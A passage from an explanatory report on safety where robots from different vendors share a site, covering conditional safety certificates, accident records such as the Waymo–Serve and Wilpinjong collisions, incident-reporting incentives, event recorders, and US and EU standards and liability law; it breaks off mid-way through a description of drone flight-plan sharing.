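The promise covers only people, so at 2 m/s the robot could still collide with a second forklift coming along the main aisle. The robot's certificate needs another demand, joined by "and", that no vehicle will enter the crossing. The detection and the messages also have to be as reliable as a safety function, because they permit a higher speed.

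Vendor A might want something in return, such as a guarantee from B's robot that lets the forklift drive faster. The two vendors' certificates would then depend on each other, and Fraunhofer IESE's procedure cannot combine such certificates. It adds certificates one at a time and rejects any whose requirements cannot be met by those already in the group, so it would reject whichever came first. The vendors could avoid this by certifying detection separately from driving, since detecting people requires no guarantee from the other robot.

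Sources also disagree somewhat about which system is in charge. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* describes systems that meet as equals and ensure safety together. Schneider and colleagues say that one system has to organise the cooperation and take responsibility for it. At the crossing, B's robot can take that role for its own speed. If both robots have to coordinate slowing down, the vendors must agree beforehand which robot leads.

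### Assessing capability and assessing risk

Conditional certificates are one part of what Schneider and colleagues call *dynamic risk management*, in which machines adjust to current conditions rather than worst-case ones. This approach combines two assessments that are easy to confuse.

A *capability assessment* determines what the machines can safely do now, given their condition and the promises they receive. If worn brakes limit B's robot to slowing at 1.0 m/s², it needs 2.3 s to stop from 2 m/s. The forklift's guarantee gives it only 1.63 s, so the robot must now stay below about 1.3 m/s.

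A *dynamic risk assessment* estimates how dangerous the current situation would be if something went wrong. It considers the machine's surroundings, not its internal workings. Worn brakes, for example, are much more dangerous at a shift change than in an aisle closed to people. The software may consider the layout, the lighting and people's likely movements. One approach at Fraunhofer IESE uses Bayesian networks to calculate how likely different outcomes are from this information.

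A robot can gain a lot of time this way, but the prediction has to be right. Suppose B's robot is driving at 2 m/s, 3 m behind a person walking in the same direction at 1.2 m/s. The gap is closing at only 0.8 m/s, so the risk looks low. If the person turns round and walks back at 1.6 m/s, the two meet after about 0.9 s with the robot still moving at about 1.1 m/s, even if it starts to react at once.

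Schneider and colleagues accept that risk prediction may rely on AI models that nobody can yet show to have the usual level of reliability. They would therefore keep a simple, conventional safety layer underneath. This layer protects people when a prediction is wrong, but it also limits the benefit of prediction, because the robot can never drive faster than the layer allows.

### What the evaluations measured

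Fraunhofer IESE and the Japanese company Hitachi tried both kinds of assessment on mobile robots for warehouses. Fraunhofer IESE reports that, in simulation, the robots could drive faster on average than with fixed safety limits. Where people and robots moved in similar directions, the evaluation predicted that robots would spend 20% less time moving. These results measure efficiency, not how often the robots would have hit somebody, and they come from the institute that developed the method.

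Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos (2021), in *Live in ConSerts*, showed that software can generate the monitoring program directly from a certificate, and tested this on one case of robot-assisted manufacturing. Automatic generation removes a chance for programmers to introduce errors, but it doesn't correct wrong conditions in the certificate.

*Safe-ROS* (2025) adds a separate supervisor that checks the safety of a nuclear-site inspection robot during operation. Tests in simulation and in a laboratory covered one rule, that the robot stops when it gets too close to an obstacle. The researchers left coordination between several machines for future work.

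*Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) is closer to a promise between machines. It concerns modular robots that split apart and join together, and its certificates predict whether a combination can do a task. Of 1,050 test episodes, 0.95% contained an unsafe commitment, well below the preset limit of 10%. In the hard cases, the method approved 95.3% of the decisions where the robot was capable and 0.21% of those where it was not. These results were better than those of the comparison methods, but a failure rate of about one in a hundred would be far too high for a promise that protects pedestrians.

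In December 2025, All About Industries (2025) reported that the European research project RoboSAPIENS had demonstrated adaptive safety logic for industrial robots, but that it was still unclear whether or how quickly the ideas would reach series products.

### What vendors would have to disclose

The methods require different amounts of information. For STPA or HAZOP, vendor B has to disclose the commands and messages that its robot exchanges. To find a problem like the quarry's confused hauler, analysts also need to know the robot's modes and what makes it switch between them. The micro level of SafeSoS requires even more information. B may reasonably worry that the integrator, or a competitor at the same meeting, will learn how its product works.

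A ConSert is easier to accept because other vendors' machines need only the guarantees and demands. B's demand for 1.63 s of warning to drive at 2 m/s reveals something about its brakes but nothing about its software. The full safety argument can go to an independent assessor who keeps it confidential. This arrangement seems the most realistic way for competitors to share this information.

Vendors would still need a common vocabulary, because the software can match a demand with a guarantee only if both name exactly the same type of service. If A offers "person detection" and B demands "unoccupied environment", the check fails even if the two mean the same thing. It would be worse to use the same name for different things, for example if A's "person" excludes somebody sitting on a pallet truck while B's includes them. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations or similar bodies to define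 the terms. The robot communication standards described earlier do not provide them, because those standards leave out safety requirements.

Certificates make some software updates easier to handle. If vendor B improves its robot's braking to 2.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.1 s to stop from 2 m/s. A new certificate can state this, and the checking software can compare it with A's guarantee without a test on the floor. But the forklift driver behind B's robot now has to keep a larger gap, and the check will miss this unless somebody has written that gap into a certificate.

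The same is true of the pedestrian who hears B's robot, hurries forward and steps in front of the forklift. This could happen even if both robots met all their safety promises. Before a vendor can write a condition for this hazard, somebody has to find it by watching people at the crossing or asking them what they do when a robot comes up behind them.

Vendor A has little reason to offer a guarantee, because B's robot saves the time while A has to pay for the assessment and may be blamed if the guarantee turns out to be false. A company that sells detectors has more reason to offer one, because the guarantee is part of its product. In Fraunhofer IESE's worked example, the robot gets its warning time from a laser scanner and the layout of the workspace, without help from another robot. A site operator could buy such a scanner for the crossing and would then need only one robot vendor to cooperate: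 B, whose robot has to accept the signal.

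## What accident records show and why they are incomplete

Accidents and near misses can reveal hazards that no analyst thought of. But few public records describe collisions between driverless machines from different vendors. The closest match among the well-documented cases happened in Los Angeles, but a person was supervising one of the machines remotely. In the other cases below that involve machines from different makers or owners, a person was at the controls of at least one machine.

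### A robotaxi hits a delivery robot

On the evening of 27 December 2024, a driverless Waymo car turned right at a junction and hit a pavement delivery robot from Serve Robotics. The car was empty. Waymo's account to the federal road-safety regulator, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives this sequence:

1. The car approached on a green light with its turn signal on.
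2. The robot was crossing the road that the car was about to enter, although the pedestrian signal showed a red hand.
3. The robot stopped in the left-most lane, and the car began turning into the right-most lane.
4. The robot set off again, and the front of the car hit it at 4 mph (about 1.8 m/s).

Waymo said its software had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object, according to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024). The car braked hard when the robot moved into its lane. Waymo programs its cars to be more cautious around pedestrians. "Inanimate" was accurate, but it describes both a box that will stay still and a robot that is about to move. The car had no information about the robot's planned movement.

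Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, which was the company's normal practice at junctions. Neither account says whether the supervisor noticed the car or mentions any message between the machines before the impact. The two companies talked afterwards about how to avoid similar collisions.

The accounts also conflict. According to Waymo's federal report, the robot paused in the left-most lane and both machines were damaged. Waymo's spokesperson said the robot paused at the kerb, and TechCrunch reported no damage. A bystander's video shows the robot reaching the kerb, backing up slightly and heading for the ramp, but does not clearly show the signal.

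### A bus in Tallinn and a crane in Arizona

On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell, injuring up to nine people, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The city's transport company said the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching, so they had hazard information that the robot needed.

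The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* summarises Starship's explanation that the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. That explains why the robot set off, but a robot that misreads a signal can still stop for a bus if it detects the bus in time.

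The two companies also disagree about what happened next. The transport company said the robot left the scene. Starship said its telemetry showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. The police were due to investigate, but the telemetry came from Starship, a party to the dispute.

A year earlier, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, without injuring anyone. The drones came from one vendor, and the crane belonged to another owner. Workers had raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, and the first drone struck it at 09:49. The crane operator stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone hit. NTSB Reports (2025), a copy of the federal accident record, puts that collision at about 09:58.

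The crane had been standing for nearly two hours, so information about it could have reached the drones before either collision. The nine minutes between the collisions were also enough time to divert the second drone, but whoever controlled it had to know why the first one crashed. The crane operator knew why, while Amazon, which controlled the drones from a distance, could not tell from the sudden loss of a drone alone whether it had hit something or failed.

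Amazon suspended its Arizona drone flights the day after two of its delivery drones crashed there and said flights would resume the following day. Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, reported that the company had already completed its internal review, while two federal agencies were only beginning their investigations.

### A dozer and an excavator that could not locate each other

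The most complete public account of a collision between machines from different makers comes from an Australian coal mine. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes how a Caterpillar dozer reversed into a 120-tonne Hitachi excavator at the Wilpinjong mine on 27 May 2019. The dozer was running by itself under a remote operator's supervision, and a person was driving the excavator.

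The mine used two virtual fence systems. A Leica system raised an alarm when a vehicle fitted with it crossed the outer boundary, and a Caterpillar system stopped dozers from leaving the inner area. Neither showed the excavator's position to the dozers or their operator. The excavator had never had the Caterpillar system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its Leica system. The excavator also stayed inside both boundaries all day, so even a working alarm would not have gone off.

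The people involved lacked the same information. After lunch, the excavator operator discussed the afternoon's work with the dozer operators, but nobody confirmed where each of the three dozers was working. The excavator operator believed they had all moved south. A ridge of earth separated the excavator from the dozers' lanes and blocked the view, but it ended at lane 16, where one dozer was still working. The remote operator was looking for a fault on a different dozer when the excavator passed the end of the ridge and entered lane 16.

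The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 m sideways, then hit it several more times while driving toward its programmed position. The dozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when its software detected that the tracks were slipping. The excavator operator tried to call for help, but the radio channel was busy. The operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

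The mine had already identified collision avoidance as a possible measure in its risk assessment but had judged it not reasonably practicable. After the accident, it fitted the excavator with a system that shares the excavator's position with the dozers. A dozer that comes within 25 m triggers an alert, and one that comes within 20 m stops. Workers who enter the area now carry a device that can stop every dozer within 400 m.

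This looks like good evidence that missing position data can cause an accident and that machines from competing makers can share that data. But the mine shared it by connecting the Hitachi to Caterpillar's system, which works well when one vendor supplies all the driverless machines. Sharing would be harder with two driverless fleets, because each vendor would want the other to join its own system.

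### Information that arrives but does not help

At another Australian mine, a driverless haul truck collided with a water cart even though the cart had a display for following the truck's path. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the control room sent the truck on a right turn at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of the cart, which was coming the other way, was not fully aware of the truck's intended path and tried to swerve after recognising it. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

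The system had displayed the truck's planned movements, but the driver had not taken them in. Drivers have to divide their attention between the display and the road, which is especially a problem at night, when this collision happened.

Reconnecting after a communications failure has caused trouble at more than one mine. RSHQ's *Coal Periodical October 2023* (2023) describes a Queensland case in which an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab during an outage. The connection came back while the operator was returning to the cab, and a driverless truck began reversing towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom away in time, and the truck damaged it. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the incident involved no equipment defects, which makes it an interaction hazard in the strict sense.

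WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss with a similar pattern. Two driverless trucks stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed. Two workers went to recover them, and the trucks drove forward as the workers were trying to board. In both cases, people approached machines that an outage had stopped. A site with two fleet controls has to coordinate two such restarts, and one vendor's trucks may start moving while the other's are still stopped.

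### Accidents within one company's fleet

Some well-known robot collisions involved only one company's machines. They are not evidence about mixed fleets, but they do show how some accidents develop.

- In December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco and blocked a third, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. Common ownership evidently does not guarantee coordination.
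- Two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine in March 2019 after losing traction at 14 and 27 km/h. BHP blamed heavy rain, as *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports. Exchanging positions does little good if neither truck can brake. A warning about the road surface might have helped.
- Three grocery-picking robots collided at an Ocado warehouse and started a fire. About 800 workers had to leave, according to ITPro's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire*, although the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid on which the robots ran. A collision between robots can therefore endanger people who were nowhere near it.

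### What the official forms ask

Official records make it hard to find every collision between two vendors' robots because most forms identify the reporting company's machine much better than the other one.

| Record | How it identifies a second machine | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| US federal crash report for automated vehicles | A category and a written description | No |
| California's collision form for automated vehicles | Details designed for road vehicles | No |
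| US severe-injury report for workplaces | A code for the type of object and a short description | No |
| Australian mine regulators' reports | Makers and models at Wilpinjong; none for the water cart | Some |

In the Los Angeles case, the federal report gives the Waymo car's make, model and year. It classes the other party as "Other, see Narrative", and the narrative mentions only "a delivery robot", so a search for "Serve", the robot's company, would miss the report. The volunteer-edited AI Incident Database names both companies' systems, but its entry relies on a single news article. The form from the California DMV, the state's vehicle licensing agency, has fields for the other vehicle's model, licence plate and identification number, but a pavement robot usually has no plate.

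Companies can also withhold parts of a federal report. Platform Aeronaut reproduces another Waymo report in which some text is redacted and marked as possibly containing confidential business information.

Accident records can count one collision twice and leave others out. Waymo (2025) explains that one federal report can cover two of its vehicles, which then take up two rows in its data. If two companies' automated cars collided, each company would normally file its own report. Counting rows would give two collisions in both cases. Waymo also notes that California police records systematically miss crashes that cause only property damage, which probably includes most low-speed bumps with small robots. The federal reporting rules originally covered any physical contact, but since June 2025 a crash has had to meet certain thresholds, so counts from before and after the change are hard to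 compare.

Even fewer records exist for robot accidents in warehouses and factories. US employers must report deaths to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, along with injuries that lead to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. They don't have to report a collision between two robots if nobody is hurt. The public injury data have no field for a machine's vendor or software version.

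A federal institute, or one of seven state departments that work with it, investigates some deaths and severe injuries in much more detail. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes Washington State's investigation into the death of a warehouse worker killed by a driverless forklift. These investigations explain individual cases well, but they begin only after somebody has died or been badly hurt.

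### Why nobody can calculate a rate for mixed sites

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as hours worked or miles driven. Researchers can estimate crash rates for automated cars because they have both crash reports and mileage. For mixed robot fleets, the accident count is incomplete, and the public records contain no measure of exposure. The most useful measure of exposure would be how often robots from different vendors meet.

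Serve told TechCrunch that the Los Angeles collision was the first between one of its robots and a robotaxi. If the two kinds of machine had met 10,000 times by then, one collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 400,000 meetings. The actual number of meetings is unknown, which makes the range even wider.

Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, was the first evaluation of its kind. It compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of mineworkers who dealt with the driverless trucks, and examined how people lost control of the situation. Such a detailed study of one site can help a mine choose better precautions, but its data cannot provide an incident rate for sites with several vendors.

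Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they could provide usable numbers sooner, but they rarely become public. In 2015, a self-driving Google car cut off a Delphi car in California and made it abandon a lane change (Fortune, 2015). The public learned about this because a Delphi manager riding in the car mentioned it to Reuters. Delphi then disputed that it had been a near miss. Outsiders could not settle the matter because there was no shared definition of a near miss and no public log from either car.

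### Why companies keep incident data to themselves

A competitor could learn a good deal about a robot's sensors and planning software from a log of every braking decision it made near a pedestrian. A claimant's lawyer could use the same log to find out when the vendor first learned of a problem. It is also often unsettled who pays after two robots collide. Waymo and Serve did not give TechCrunch a concrete answer on how they would handle liability for a more damaging collision.

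Companies also have reputations to protect, and they tend to publish the part of the story that clears their product. When one of Fortescue's driverless trucks backed into another in 2019, the company insisted that its haulage system had not failed, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous truck collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek*. That may well be true, but machines can collide without any system failing. After a driverless Rio Tinto train hit stationary wagons, the company said nobody had been in the immediate vicinity. OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* reports that the union called this account incomplete and said five people had been working further down the line.

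Another problem is economic. The company that prepares a report pays for it, while its rivals share the benefit. Suppose five vendors operate on similar sites. Investigating a near miss and writing it up costs one vendor €2,500, and the lesson saves each of the five €2,000.

| What the vendors do | Result for vendor A |
|---|---|
| Only A reports | Loses €500 |
| All five report once | Gains €7,500 |
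| The other four report and A does not | Gains €8,000 |
| Nobody reports | €0 |

Every vendor does better if all five report than if nobody does, but each saves €500 by leaving the work to the others. If a report also has a 1% chance of costing its author €1 million in a lawsuit, its expected cost rises by €10,000, and the vendors no longer benefit even from an agreement that all five will report. A vendor counts compensation for an injured person as a cost, even though it isn't a waste from society's point of view.

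Incidents in mixed fleets are also harder to report because they usually involve another vendor's product. If vendor A publishes a near miss with vendor B's robot, B may see it as an accusation. The customer may not want to be named either.

Companies also take a risk when they withhold information. California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's former rival Cruise in 2023 after a collision and what InsideEVs calls "subsequent reporting issues". The threat of suspension encourages companies to disclose information about serious crashes that the authorities already know about, but it does little to make them report near misses recorded only in their own logs.

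### Reporting without blame

US aviation deals with the fear of punishment by separating the people who collect reports from those who enforce the rules. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

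A similar scheme for robots could collect reports from workers as well as vendors. A report from the pedestrian who hurried in front of the forklift would be especially valuable, because neither robot's log would show why the pedestrian hurried. The scheme still couldn't produce an accident rate, since the number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them.

The Wilpinjong inquiry shows what a less punitive approach can achieve. The regulator's initial assessment found no material breaches of safety law, so it chose a type of investigation that does not gather evidence for a prosecution. The mine operator and workers' representatives took part. The regulator published preliminary information within a month and the full report, which names the makers and the failed sensor, after about four months. The mine then adopted the engineering measure it had previously rejected, though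 this is a change at only one mine and there is no measured fall in accidents. Such cooperation may also be harder to get when somebody has been badly hurt or a company has probably broken the law.

Mining regulators also share lessons between states. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 4 April 2025* (2025) included the water cart collision from Western Australia. In May 2025, the regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) listed proximity detection and collision avoidance among five critical controls that its inspectors would check at mines with autonomous equipment.

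Anonymizing reports can remove details that other sites need, though. WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incidents* gives short summaries without names, such as a light vehicle hitting the rear trailer of a road train. That is enough for a general lesson about traffic, but too little to describe a hazard that arises only when A's forklifts run one software version and B's robots another. A scheme for mixed sites would do better to remove the names of the people and the site but keep the models and software versions. If only a few sites use that combination, these details could still identify the site, so the scheme might have to send the full report only to sites that have both products.

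### What a robot event recorder would need to keep

A recorder can supply details that witnesses miss, as flight recorders do for aircraft. Many robots already log their own movements, and Starship used its telemetry to defend its account of the Tallinn collision. But investigators lack records from both machines that they can align.

Combining the two companies' records into one reconstruction requires their clocks to agree. The Waymo car hit the Serve robot at about 1.8 m/s. At that speed, a half-second difference between the clocks would put the car 0.9 m too far forward or back in the reconstruction. That could change whether the robot appears to have set off before or after the car entered its lane.

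A useful record of two robots on a shared site would contain each machine's position, speed, operating mode, commands, detected objects and software version. At 200 bytes per entry and ten entries a second, this comes to about 173 MB a day, or 1.2 GB a week, so storage is not much of an obstacle. Video would take far more space and raise privacy questions for everyone who works there.

A recorder that saves data only after a collision or hard braking would leave many near misses unrecorded. At the blind crossing, nothing would trigger the recorder on A's forklift, so half the evidence would be lost. To prevent this, both recorders would have to keep all their data for a few days, or a trigger on one robot would have to make the other save its data too.

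If the site operator can combine the logs, it can search them for near misses that nobody reported. One measure from road-safety research, post-encroachment time, is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If the forklift clears the pedestrian's path at 10:42:15.0 and the pedestrian steps there at 10:42:15.8, the interval is 0.8 s. The first time comes from the forklift's log and the second from detections by B's robot. The operator could also use the logs to count how often the two vendors' robots met, then calculate a near-miss rate for its site and check whether the rate changed after a software update.

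## Who must control a hazard that no single vendor controls

Suppose the combined logs show that vendor A's forklift repeatedly comes within a second of hitting pedestrians at the crossing. Somebody has to lower a speed limit, move a route or change a program, but no single party can do all of that for both fleets.

### From the vendor to the site operator

The American safety standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, comes from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a US trade group. It has three parts, one for each party. A3 (2026) published the third part on 23 April, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes how the three fit together.

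| Part | Written for | Main requirement | Which environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020, reaffirmed in 2026) | Vendor | Build a robot with acceptable risk and pass on the information others need to use it safely | Specified: where the vendor says the robot can work |
| 2 (2023) | Integrator | Assess and reduce the risks of the robot or fleet on the actual site | Deployed: the site as installed |
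| 3 (2026) | User, normally the site operator | Keep the risk acceptable and manage changes | Current: the site as it is today |

A hazard can appear wherever two of these environments differ. Vendor B might specify that its robot can share aisles with vehicles travelling at up to 1.5 m/s, while vendor A's forklifts travel at 2 m/s. The integrator must find that mismatch. Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, writes in *The Latest in Robot Safety Standards* that the integrator must assess the entire facility where the robots will operate, because an existing building may not match what the vendor specified.

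Jeff Pratt, who chaired the R15.08 committee, presented draft clauses of Part 2 in *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* (Pratt, 2022). Under the draft, the integrator had to reduce any risk that arose during integration and that the vendor's information did not cover. The handbook had to describe the interfaces between components, including equipment already on the site. The integrator also had to list limits on later changes, such as adding mirrors, reflectors or glass doors, because these can disturb safety sensors. A site operator who hangs a mirror at the blind crossing to help pedestrians could therefore make the robots' scanners less reliable.

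Under the published Part 2, the integrator still performs the risk assessment and tells the user about the risks that remain, according to The Robot Report. A user who modifies the robots takes on the duties of a manufacturer or integrator. Some integrators may also have more responsibility than they expected. Shortly after Part 1 came out, an industry expert named Wise warned in Automation World's *Mobile Robot Safety Standard Published* that some integrators were in effect becoming manufacturers.

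R15.08 may not cover both machines at the crossing. Franklin explains that it covers autonomous mobile robots, but covers automated guided vehicles only if they carry a robot arm. Other guided vehicles come under the older B56.5 standard. If A's forklift is a guided vehicle without an arm, its installers and those of B's robot will follow different standards. For B's integrator, the forklift is then part of the environment, like the racking, but the forklift moves and its software changes.

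Plant Services' *Robotics safety gets an upgrade* notes that following these standards is often voluntary in the United States, which has no equivalent of Europe's machinery law. US workplace law does require employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, a duty that falls more directly on the site operator than on either vendor. A pavement has no site operator in this sense. *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* (Contreras, 2023) quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who found that US state officials disagreed about whether the states or the federal government should deal with delivery robots.

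### When separate machines count as one

Two international standards deal with combined machinery, but neither fits the crossing well.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in its first part and their applications and cells in its second. A3 publishes the American version, R15.06, which adds a third part for users because, as Franklin explains, ISO standards are not allowed to set requirements for them. Franklin defines industrial robots as arms fixed in place, so the standard would matter where B's robot delivers parts to such an arm, but it has little bearing on a robot meeting a forklift.

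ISO 11161 covers machinery integrated into a system. A 2024 draft of the new edition defines such a system as two or more machines that can operate independently, "are interconnected by controls and act together in a coordinated manner". By June 2026, a final draft to replace the 2007 edition was in ISO's approval phase.

The 2024 draft treats an integrated system as a new machine that needs its own risk assessment, which must consider hazards from the machines' positions and from outside influences. The draft also applies when a modification gives an existing system a new configuration, function, capability or location. A component machine may be mobile, and the integrator may be the user. These provisions would suit the crossing if the two fleets counted as one system.

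But the two fleets' controls are not connected, so the machines are not "interconnected by controls", and each is covered by the standard for its own type. If the site operator later links the fleets' emergency stops or puts both fleets under one control program, the definition starts to apply and somebody has to assess the combined system. The operator may become the integrator by ordering the change. This gives the operator an incentive to leave the fleets unconnected, which is more dangerous but involves less paperwork and responsibility.

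### The change that nobody reassesses

Responsibility is easiest to lose after everybody has finished their part of the job. Suppose the site develops like this:

1. In March, an integrator installs A's forklifts and assesses the whole floor. There are no other robots.
2. In September, the site operator buys B's robots directly from B. B's installer assesses them in a building that already contains forklifts, and limits their speed at the crossing.
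3. In February, B sends out an update that makes its robots brake harder and pass on the other side.

The September assessment covers the crossing from only one side. B's installer can slow B's robots but cannot change the forklifts, and may not have their braking figures. Nobody has reopened the March assessment, whose author assumed that the forklifts would be the only robots on site.

In February, even the one-sided assessment may be missing. Vendor B tests the updated robot and finds it still meets its specification. The installer's contract has ended, and nobody has told vendor A about the update. The site operator modified nothing, so the rule about users who modify robots does not clearly apply.

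Part 3 of R15.08 helps here in principle because, according to A3, it emphasises managing changes to both the robot application and the current operating environment. B's update changes B's application, and it also changes the environment for A's forklifts. The site operator should therefore reconsider both. But the operator is the party least able to work out what the update changed. The software company NAiSE has also said that many of its customers don't realise they are the integrator.

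A vendor's own safety review doesn't address hazards that no single vendor controls, because even a thorough review covers only one product. Patrick Sobalvarro of Veo Robotics, which made safety systems for robot arms, told Contreras that certification took another two years with 35 engineers, and that the testing company TÜV Rheinland reviewed every software change afterwards.

A purchase contract could require the vendor to supply the missing information. Before each update, the vendor would state whether it changes the robot's top speed, braking, protective fields, passing side, restart rule or response to emergency stops. The operator would arrange a joint test only if one of these changes. If a quarter of the updates in the earlier example changed anything on the list, the 24 pairwise retests a year would fall to six. The saving depends on the vendor recognising which changes matter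 to other machines, so the operator would still want to watch the crossing for a few days after every update.

### Assemblies in the EU Machinery Regulation

European law regulates vendors more directly. Under the Machinery Regulation of 2023, the manufacturer must assess the risks of a machine before selling it or putting it into service. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January.

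Like ISO 12100, the regulation treats an assembly of machines as machinery if it functions "as an integral whole". Whoever assembles them for use then has a manufacturer's duties for the whole. The European Commission's guide to the older directive, which uses nearly the same definition, lists as criteria a common function, a common control system and units that directly affect each other's operation. A's forklifts and B's robots affect each other at the crossing, but they have separate controls and arguably separate functions, so they probably do not form an assembly. In that case, nobody has to declare the combination safe.

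The rules on later changes don't close this gap either. Somebody who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. The change has to meet several conditions:

- It is physical or digital, and happens after the machine has been sold or put into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
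- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Buying B's robots does not modify A's forklift. B's update modifies B's robot, but B planned the update. Either change can make the crossing more dangerous without meeting the definition.

For driverless mobile machinery, the regulation relies mainly on the individual machine. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. These rules do not require the machine to send a warning to another vendor's machine when it detects a person. The regulation does require that connecting another device to a machine not lead to a hazardous situation. A vendor that accepts outside warnings must therefore ensure that a bad message cannot cause harm. This is sensible, but it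 gives a cautious vendor another reason not to accept outside warnings.

Employers have a broader duty under the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work. Those who share a workplace must cooperate, coordinate their precautions and inform one another of the risks. If a logistics company runs B's robots in a warehouse where another company runs A's forklifts, the two companies must tell each other about hazards such as the crossing. The duty covers employers on the site, so it may not apply to a vendor with no workers there. The directive predates connected robots and does not require machines to exchange information.

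### Liability when two products meet

The new Product Liability Directive applies after an accident. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products sold or put into service after that date. A site will therefore have some machines under the old rules and some under the new for many years.

A manufacturer is liable for harm that a defective product causes, even if it was not negligent. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, "including by means of inter-connection". Vendor A will therefore find it harder to argue that it only had to consider forklifts working alone, especially if its brochure advertises mixed fleets.

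Suppose the forklift hits the pedestrian. The pedestrian can claim against A because its forklift entered a blind crossing too fast. A claim against B is harder because B's robot detected the person and slowed, and the public can hardly expect a robot to warn another company's forklift if no robots on the market do so. If such warnings became common, a robot without them might start to look defective. If the court found both products defective and both vendors liable for the same injury, the pedestrian could recover the full amount from either vendor, and the vendors would have to settle how to split it between themselves.

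A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can still be liable if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

The directive also weakens one reason for keeping logs secret. Once a claimant presents facts that make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. But this happens only after somebody has been hurt and has sued. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for work, so if two robots wreck each other and nobody is hurt, their owner must rely on ordinary contract and negligence law.

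### What the Data Act lets a site operator demand

Of the three European laws, the Data Act comes closest to live sharing. It has applied since 12 September 2025. Connected products sold after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give users direct access to the products' data where relevant and technically feasible.

The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product, which here is normally the site operator. If the operator cannot get the data directly from B's robot, it can request them from the company that holds them. That company must provide the data free of charge, in the same quality that it has itself and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time. The operator can also tell the company to send the data to a third party, such as vendor A. The company may charge A a reasonable fee, and A may not use the data to develop a competing robot.

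So the operator could demand a stream of positions and protective stops from B's robots and pass it to A. That would be more than the two fleets exchange in the example, but it would have several limits at the crossing.

| Limit in the Data Act | Effect at the crossing |
|---|---|
| It covers data that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable | A detection that B's robot uses for a moment and never makes available may fall outside |
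| It covers raw and pre-processed data, but not insights that the company's own complex algorithms derive from them | B could argue that "person, 4 m ahead, walking" is such an insight |
| It mostly exempts products from companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets | Many young robot companies owe nothing |
| It protects trade secrets | B can insist on confidentiality measures, and can withhold the data if nobody agrees to them |
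| It sets no standard for delay or reliability as a safety function | A cannot safely let the forklift drive faster because of the data |

A company can refuse outright to disclose a trade secret only in exceptional circumstances, when it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage despite the precautions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed also allowing refusal when there is a high risk that the secret would leak to countries with weaker protection.

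None of the three laws requires vendors to exchange live hazard information. The Data Act gives the site operator a right to ask for data, but it doesn't require vendors to share any unless the operator uses that right. Even if vendor B sends all its hazard information, vendor A has no duty to build a forklift that reacts to it.

### How competing drone operators share their flights

Drones show that competitors can share what their machines are about to do. ASTM F3548, a standard from 2021, sets out how the companies that provide flight-planning services to drone operators exchange plans. An operator may provide this service for itself. The plan for a flight is a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. Before take-off, the exchange works like this:

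1. The operator's software works out which blocks the drone needs.
2. It asks a shared index which other companies have flights in that area at that time. The index shows whom to ask, while the detailed plans stay with the companies.
3. It requests the detailed plans directly from those companies.
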